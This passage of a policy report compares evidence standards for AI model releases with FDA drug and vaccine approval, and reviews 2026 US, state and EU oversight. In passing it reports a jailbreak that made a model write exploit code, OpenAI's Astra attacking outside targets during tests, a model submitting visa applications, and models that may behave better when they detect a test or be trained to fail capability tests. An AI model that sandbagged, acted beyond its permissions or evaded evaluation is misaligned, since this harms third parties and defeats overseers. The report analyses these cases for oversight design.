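| Two trials, at least one successful | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The FDA rarely accepts evidence as weak as the last rule allows, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out some other deterrents, including lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug.

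AI developers face a much weaker deterrent than drug companies, because their tests are cheap relative to the reward. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $1 million and releasing the model is worth $10 billion. Training may have cost far more, but that money is already spent by the time the developer tests the model. With a 5% false-pass rate, a developer that knows its model is unsafe would still gain an average of $499 million by submitting it. To deter that developer, the false-pass rate would have to be below 1 in 10,000. To demonstrate a rate that low, testers would need to run the tests on about 30,000 independent cases known to be dangerous and catch every one.

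A regulator could instead charge developers a penalty for each failed application. In this example, a penalty of about $525 million would cancel the expected gain. But it would also fall on honest developers whose safe models failed by bad luck, and some of them might stop applying.

Bates and colleagues prefer a reward that grows with the evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this idea to evidence that builds up over time. It scores the evidence like a series of bets against the claim that the product is worthless. The score starts at 1. If the product is worthless, the score has at most a one in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a one in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

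Suppose taking part costs a company $10 million. The regulator lets the company earn $50 million once the score reaches 10, and another $500 million once it reaches 100. A company with a worthless product can expect at most $5 million from each permission (50 ÷ 10 and 500 ÷ 100), or $10 million in total, so it cannot profit on average, no matter when it chooses to stop. A company with a good product can earn the full $550 million. A regulator could widen the release of an AI model in similar steps. But this limits only what a bluffing developer can expect to earn, and a disaster during the limited release could cost far more.

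A standard of evidence high enough to deter every bad product also keeps out some good ones. Tetenov shows that a regulator with a reasonable estimate of how many good and bad products companies might propose would always set a somewhat lower standard, accepting a few slightly harmful products to avoid losing more good ones. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator also weighs these two kinds of error against each other, taking into account how companies decide whether to apply.

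### When the judge is wrong

An outside judge can set the wrong threshold too. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated the best false-pass rate for trials of drugs against 25 of the most lethal diseases. They looked for the rate that minimized the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs with side effects and rejecting effective ones, counting a wrong rejection as worse for more harmful diseases. The usual standard is 2.5%. The best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no existing therapies, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. By this measure, the FDA was too strict about some diseases and too lax about others.

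Bates and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how companies would respond. If the false-pass rate were 25%, a trial cost $50 million and approval brought $1 billion in profit, a company would gain $200 million on average by submitting a placebo. This is a strong objection to a 25% rate, but it doesn't show that 2.5% is right for every disease. Tetenov estimates that a regulator could allow a rate close to 15% for a drug of average profitability and still deter companies from submitting worthless ones, but could barely relax the standard for the best-selling drugs.

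FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that the FDA has a reason to be too strict. Newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug it approves, but people who die waiting for a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". To put this in the release formula, suppose an official gets 1% of the credit for a product's benefit but 10% of the blame for any harm. The official's limit is then (0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.01%, which is ten times stricter than society's 0.1%.

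Regulatory capture can have the opposite effect. It happens when a regulator serves the companies it oversees, perhaps because its staff hope to work for them later or rely on them for information. An official who counted the whole benefit but only 10% of the harm would accept a risk of 1%, just as the developer would. Established companies may also lobby for a strict bar that new rivals cannot afford to meet. Politicians can also press a regulator, as Trump did over hydroxychloroquine. A published, measurable bar makes it easier to notice when a regulator departs from it, though it prevents none of these problems.

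Delay is another argument against a powerful judge. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an evaluator that commits to a standard of evidence produces the ideal result if research is free and delay does no harm. If research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, society does better when the company decides when to stop testing and submits a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. More bad products then get approved, but companies abandon fewer good ones. An evaluator that can hold out for more evidence asks for too much, because it neither pays for the research nor considers the company's gain from approval.

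This is a good argument against open-ended reviews of AI models. It is a weaker argument for leaving the release decision to developers, because even in this arrangement the evaluator can refuse. Henry and Ottaviani also treat patients, or doctors acting for them, as the evaluators in the early days of drug regulation. Patients can refuse a drug they think is too risky, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with AI may never have used the model or had any say in its release.

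### Assumptions that fail for AI

The approval models assume that a test's error rate is known. In a drug trial, random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug would pass by luck. Nobody can do the same calculation for a test of whether an AI model can help build a weapon. The result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and on whether the model performs as well as it can, which OpenAI doubted it could reliably check with Astra. A regulator could work out the false-pass rate it needed and still not know whether a test achieved it.

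A drug company also has a reason to test carefully, because a small, sloppy trial will probably fail to show that its drug works. But an AI developer that tests carelessly for a dangerous ability will probably not find it. An outside judge that only read the developer's results would therefore miss much of the problem. It would need some control over the testing, or a rule that the developer must show the model is well below the threshold, as Anthropic's earlier policy required.

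The basic models of Tetenov and of Bates and colleagues also assume that applicants know whether their products are good. AI developers often don't know whether a model is dangerous. A developer that believes its dangerous model is safe will expect to pass, so a strict bar won't deter it from applying. Tetenov extends the result to uncertain applicants, but only if the regulator would accept their beliefs as reasonable. That condition fails if developers are as over-optimistic as Guerreiro and colleagues assume.

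The two-stage policy works only if the regulator can undo a release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thieves or the public have already copied. If a release can't be undone, a trial with limited users cannot inform a later decision to withdraw the model, so the regulator has to decide based on what it knows beforehand. Some harm can also occur before release, which these models of regulation leave out. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a standard of evidence that applied only to releases would not have prevented the break-in.

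The argument about who bears the harm depends less on good measurement. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster well enough to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, so neither a regulator nor a developer could apply those limits exactly. But the tenfold gap between the limits comes only from the developer's shares of the benefit and the harm. A developer that takes all the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm will accept ten times too much risk, even if everyone agrees on the size of the risk.

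## Which outside judges of AI safety exist now, and what bars do they apply?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, then allowed them back less than three weeks later. It did not publish the standard the models had failed or the one they later met. American states, the European Commission and private assessors working inside the companies now have some say over AI safety too. Most hold developers to standards the developers wrote themselves.

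### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The White House had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The signed order calls for access up to 30 days before release, compared with a reported 90 in the earlier draft.

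The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, makes the final decision on which models qualify. The developer of a covered model can give the government early access to it and help choose the trusted partners that receive it before everyone else.

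This benchmark is a capability threshold, used to identify models that deserve a closer look. The order contains no sufficiency criterion, meaning no result that would make a covered model fit for release. Strictly, it didn't need one, because it rules out any mandatory licence or approval. But Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not specify what might happen to a company that declines to take part. A developer reading it on 3 June could reasonably have concluded that the decision to release a model was still its own.

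### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

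The company responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported the method, which they used to get the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

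Anthropic disputed that the method mattered, but not that it worked. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The government has not published its own account, so most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, whose product was in question.

If Anthropic's account is right, the dispute was more about the standard than the facts. If the government required that nobody be able to get round a model's safeguards at all, Fable 5 failed, but so would every other model on sale. Anthropic argued that applying that standard across the industry would halt all new releases. Fable 5 would have passed if the standard was only that a bypass must not give attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The letter did not specify which of these standards, if either, the government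 had in mind.

The legal tool also fitted the problem badly. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, an analysis in Just Security, concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that an activity needs a licence, and the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A rule based on nationality does little to address a gap in a model's safeguards, since an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5. The models went offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality.

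There is a fair case for acting first. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. Three days after launch, nobody could be sure how much more the new method might unlock. A suspension can be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. But the government could have acted first without keeping its reasons secret from the company for long, or from the public afterwards. Just Security pointed out that if the Commerce Department had published the threat it saw and the steps that would remove it, it could have ended speculation that it was singling Anthropic out. The company was already in a separate feud with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

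### How the models came back

According to people interviewed by Bloomberg for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that their joint work had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could restore certain trusted partners' access to Mythos 5. The letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

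Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the method in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method over 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This is the only published figure about what changed. It does not show whether the government required 99% or would have accepted 90%, so another developer with a similar problem could not tell how good its own fix needed to be.

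Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's technical opinion cannot explain why the government objected to Fable 5 on 12 June but not on 30 June.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order ruling out mandatory approval.

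The uncertainty also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, and released it more widely on 9 July. Before its 2020 trial began, Pfizer could work out how many cases in the vaccine group would be too many. OpenAI had nothing comparable to plan around, so it could only ask officials what they wanted and wait.

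### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the review framework by the August deadline, and the White House invited the large developers to Washington on 4 August to discuss it. Forlini, who reported on the meeting in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), wrote that the administration had no plans to publish the text.

Keeping the test secret has advantages. Attackers can use a detailed test of hacking ability to learn which skills are worth having and to measure their own tools, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores mean little. Because a model that scores below the capability threshold escapes the review, developers would be tempted to aim for a low score. A developer that knew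 the questions could train a model to fail them while leaving most of its hacking skill intact.

These reasons justify hiding only the questions. Professional exam boards often keep their questions secret but publish the pass mark and explain how to appeal. The government could announce, for example, that it will review any model that completes more than 30% of a secret set of tasks, and that it will object to a release if testers can restore that ability within 100 hours. Publishing these thresholds would not teach anyone to hack. On 3 August five Democratic senators similarly asked for a public framework, an explanation of how developers could appeal, and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, a week after that deadline.

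Critics with very different politics have attacked the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in July, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, that the framework might be worse than an "FDA for AI". Londoño doesn't want one, but thinks that a regulator set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons, accept challenges and stay within the powers Congress gave it.

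Londoño also reads the June suspension as a warning that companies that refuse the tests will face retaliation. The evidence for this is thin, because Anthropic had not refused. By its own account, it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others. The suspension instead suggests that cooperating gave a company no assurance about what the government would do next.

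The secrecy is also uneven. According to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and sent joint comments, and the White House accepted their request that developers be free to run comparison tests during development without interference. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were largely left out of the preview. The companies under review therefore helped shape rules that their smaller rivals and the public could not read.

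The framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, which are the hardest to withdraw once released. Conner also asks whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, it could shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which produced some of the most worrying findings about OpenAI's Astra.

### Anthropic's proposals

In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models returned, it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and called for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Anthropic had reason to want legal protections because it was in a dispute with its regulator, but a statute would also limit the company, since it could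 let the government stop a release without relying on an export law.

The company also tried to supply part of the missing standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic published an early version after Fable 5's return. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

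- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, attackers gained nothing that other models didn't already offer. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would therefore probably rank at the bottom of Anthropic's own scale.

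That result deserves some suspicion, because the company wrote the scale just after losing its best product for nearly three weeks. The scale's baseline also moves, so the same jailbreak can score lower over time. One of the draft's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects it. This makes sense for a single old flaw. But if all the leading models become more dangerous together, a jailbreak of any one of them will add little to what the others offer, and its score will fall while the total danger rises. OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases has a similar weakness.

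The scale also doesn't set the severity level at which a model should be taken off the market. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could use it to agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether that justifies removing the model. A government could set that level by promising, for example, to suspend a model only for an unrepaired jailbreak at CJS-3 or above.

### What changed between September and December

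On 29 September the White House moved towards self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, stop them from hacking other systems, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce them. Cato viewed this plan more favourably than the classified review. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered.

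A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Like the June suspension, this action was a response to a particular event and was not based on a published standard.

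The government's own testers also now have closer ties to the president's staff. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the PBS News version of the story, describes concerns about the centre's independence. Political pressure can influence an outside judge's decisions, as the FDA's critics suspected it had over hydroxychloroquine.

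On 3 December the White House published dates for the September promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

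An auditor who starts work on 31 December may have to wait a month for an agreed minimum standard to audit against, and the company will have written it. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. But a company that publishes its minimum standards in January will have committed itself to them before its auditor reports, which the government did not do for Fable 5.

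### What the state laws require

Three American states have laws aimed at frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and whether its safeguards are adequate. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

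SB 53's definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. In terms of the previous section's release formula, the law addresses the size of the harm, H, but sets no limit on its probability, p, so the developer chooses how much risk is too much.

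A weak framework can therefore satisfy the law. For example, a developer could say it will add safeguards only if a model can build a biological weapon entirely by itself. Almost any other developer would call that reckless, but the company could still comply with SB 53 by publishing the rule, explaining its reasoning and following the rule. It could also change the rule later if it published and justified the change.

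The law mainly makes it harder for developers to quietly break their published promises. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. In California, it now risks a lawsuit from the state's attorney general and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small compared with the potential rewards, at 0.01% of the value of a model worth $10 billion. Legal liability may also encourage companies to promise less, since they can't be sued for breaking commitments they never made. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" would be much harder to enforce than a fixed limit on successful jailbreaks.

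New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same approach. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was an external bar, though a vague one that a court would have had to interpret. Changes negotiated by the governor removed that prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law.

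Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states. Audits could catch a developer that skips tests or misreports results. They will be less useful against a badly chosen threshold if auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, because the reckless developer in the earlier example would pass every year.

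### The European code

The EU has come closest to creating an outside judge with real power. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic" risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives these companies a recognized way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the act.

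A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define levels of risk in measurable terms, state in advance which risks it will accept and why, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, and must send the Commission a report on each model. The code doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk, so each developer chooses its own.

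The code does decide which dangers a developer has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but three months later it announced that it would sign the code, which requires it to assess manipulation. Anthropic, which also signed, has to consider nuclear and radiological weapons for the European authorities even though its own policy no longer mentions them. An outside list can therefore keep a company assessing a danger that its own policy has dropped, even when the outside body sets no limit.

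Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In serious cases the Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

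This is close to the FDA's "appropriately justified" standard of 2023, since the company proposes a figure and the authority can reject it. But the FDA had decades of experience with vaccines and had recently published numbers that anyone could compare with a proposal. The Commission has neither for AI. Until it rejects a developer's criteria, or explains why it accepted them, outsiders won't know how strict it is.

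### Assessors inside the companies

Private assessors used to test a model for a few days or weeks before release. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies called for outside organizations to place their own staff inside the developers. More than 100 researchers and others welcomed the idea in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), but asked for safeguards. They said an evaluator should not be owned or governed by an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control over what it publishes. Each company should also use several evaluators and let readers see where they disagree.

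Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six people from METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed Anthropic's data on research speed, received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

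This kind of access can expose careless testing, which no published standard can do. Someone inside the company can see which tests the staff abandoned, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what engineers said in private. METR now works at both companies and, if its agreements allow, could compare them using a single definition of faster AI research, which can't be done from their published thresholds.

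Redactions remain a problem. Neither company's arrangement gives outsiders full editorial control in the open letter's literal sense, although few companies would let outsiders publish their trade secrets. How much the redactions matter depends on what the company removes. Readers of a report as heavily redacted as METR's October assessment of Anthropic have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's, though METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. A delay can also make a report useless. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a report held back for a month would have come out after the model.

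Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work full-time inside large banks. Bank examiners work for a regulator and can check a bank's capital against a published minimum. Under international rules, a bank must hold capital in the safest form equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and the regulator can order a bank that falls short to change course. METR's staff also have access and work inside the company they examine, but they have no minimum to apply and no regulator to back them. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. It could certainly produce better information, but Anthropic's executives, or a government that reads the report, would still decide whether to act on it.

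### Scoring the arrangements

Current proposals differ widely, as two statements from autumn 2026 show. Six countries and ten companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also known as the Paris Call, in November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limit on risk, so it contains no bar to assess. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for AI models to go through an approval process like the FDA's.

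The table scores the other arrangements on the five properties of an evidence bar. For the laws, the European code and the assessors, the bar is the developer's own, and the entries describe what each arrangement adds to it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the bar? | Fixed before the data? | Public? | Measurable? | Who judges that it is met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government | No sign that it was | No | Unknown | The Commerce Department |
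| Classified US framework, August 2026 | The US government | Unknown | No | Unknown | The NSA decides which models are covered; nobody has formal power over release |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Each company | Internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | The promises are; the standards do not have to be | Not so far | The company, with a hired auditor and a board committee |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | Yes, but the developer can change it | Yes | Only if the developer makes it so | The developer; states can punish broken promises, and Illinois adds auditors from 2028 |
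| EU code of practice | The developer, in a form the code prescribes | Yes | Partly: the Commission sees more than the public | Partly: the code asks for measurable risk levels | The developer first; the Commission can overrule it |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Partly: frameworks change often | The wording is; the companies can redact evidence | Partly | The developer; assessors can publish a disagreement |

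## Where does the comparison with vaccines break down?

No oversight arrangement in 2026 gives an outside body a published test of whether an AI model is safe enough to release. One explanation is that AI is too unlike vaccines for such a test to work. Each difference might rule out an external test altogether, or might only require a different kind of test.

### Showing that a danger is absent

A vaccine maker has to show that vaccinated people fall ill less often than others, whereas an AI developer usually has to show that something does not happen, such as a model helping a terrorist. A test in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

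Suppose a harmful event has a probability p of happening in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a model completes a number of test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by that number. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 500 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 failures a day if people gave the model a million tasks a day. To show that failures happen less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without one.

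Vaccine trials ran into the same limit. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine can cause a dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelets, with a reported US rate of about three cases per million doses. A trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would have about a 6% chance of including at least one case, and one case could not show that the vaccine caused it. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in boys and young men. Among boys aged 16 and 17, the reported rate was about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 28,000 vaccinated boys of that age to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

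Surveillance found both problems. American doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a national database run by the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By 13 April 2021, after nearly seven million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the agencies knew of six women with clots in the brain and low platelets. The agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine, lifted the pause ten days later with a warning, and restricted the vaccine the following year. Reports from Israel and the US military drew attention to myocarditis that spring, and the FDA added a warning in June.

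The FDA never required proof of one-in-a-million safety before release. It required enough volunteers to reveal the common reactions and relied on monitoring to find rarer ones. An AI standard could also combine testing before release with monitoring afterward, but monitoring worked for vaccines because the harm came one patient at a time, and officials could act after six cases. An attack planned with an AI model might kill thousands of people before anyone filed a report. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the most severe AI harms could create conditions that are hard to escape, which limits how much a regulator can learn by trial and error. Monitoring after release suits near misses and frequent, smaller harms such as fraud. Protection against rare disasters has to come mostly before release, when the rule of three is hardest to satisfy.

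A vaccine trial with three million volunteers would be impractical, but AI testers may be able to afford three million automated runs. However, those runs sample only the situations the testers wrote, so three million variations on one simulated office reveal little about how a model would behave in a power station.

Testers can also avoid part of the problem by measuring what a model can do instead of how often it does harm. If experts with full access cannot get a model to carry out an essential step of an attack, even with its refusals removed, testers don't need to sample millions of ordinary conversations. Most capability thresholds work this way, though developers have found it harder to rule out abilities as models improve. Measuring ability helps less with harm a model does on its own initiative, where frequency matters. When the UK's AI Security Institute more clearly ruled out internet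 access, OpenAI's Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

A regulator can't reasonably demand proof that a rate is zero, but it can set a limit and require the upper bound on the rate to fall below it. The standard for showing that something is absent is therefore a maximum rather than a minimum. In 2020, the FDA set such a limit for vaccines tested against an existing one, which had to rule out a risk of disease more than 10% higher than with the existing vaccine.

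### A trial without a pass mark

Most tests of AI's dangerous abilities are exams, which measure the harm only indirectly. The closest thing AI researchers have to a vaccine trial is the experiment in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

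The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes the 95% range ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

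Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

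The trial was too small, given how few participants finished the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish them. They calculated that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, but they were asking whether AI helps novices, and nobody had said how small the benefit had to be to count as a pass. The table applies some possible pass rules to the results.

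| Possible rule for passing the models | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No statistically significant benefit on the main outcome | None found | Yes |
| Best estimate of the benefit below 1.5 times | 0.79 | Yes |
| Upper bound below 3 times | 2.62 | Yes |
| Upper bound below 2 times | 2.62 | No |
| No significant benefit on any task among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% grew cells successfully with AI, 62.5% without | No |

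The first rule is the worst, though people often read trials this way, because it rewards small studies. A trial with ten people in each group would almost never find a significant benefit. The FDA closed the same loophole for vaccines by setting a requirement for the lower confidence bound, and an AI standard would need one for the upper bound. If AI made no difference and 6% of each group finished, a trial would need roughly 1,400 people to have a 90% chance of showing an upper bound below 2. If half of each group could finish, about 90 people would be enough. An easier task makes the trial cheaper and more precise, but provides less evidence about whether a novice could complete the hard parts.

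The models were also at least six months old when the results came out in February 2026, and several generations behind by the end of that year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case at the frontier. A trial that takes eight weeks in the laboratory and months to analyse is too slow to be the basis for each release decision.

A large novice trial could still support quicker tests. The FDA accepted antibody measurements for updated vaccines because the original vaccine had been through a trial that counted cases of illness. Similarly, a regulator could run a novice trial every year or so and compare each new model with the tested ones on automated exams. The earlier result would apply to any model that scored no higher. But most new models would score higher, and the earlier trial would then provide little reassurance about them.

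Medicine also relies on proxies. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA approves most or all new drugs on "surrogate endpoints" such as tumour growth, instead of waiting for survival data. Researchers can later check whether a surrogate predicted survival. They can't check an AI model's virology exam scores against real weapons attempts. They can check them against laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that high scores overstate how much a model helps a novice. An outside body could set a threshold using such measures, but it would have less reason than the FDA to trust that the result reflects the real risk.

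### Models that notice tests, and attackers who adapt

A vaccine does not work better because it is in a trial, but an AI model may behave better in a test than in use. Astra's testers could not rule this out. More runs would not solve the problem, because even three million failure-free runs of a test that the model recognises would put an upper limit on its failure rate only when it recognises a test.

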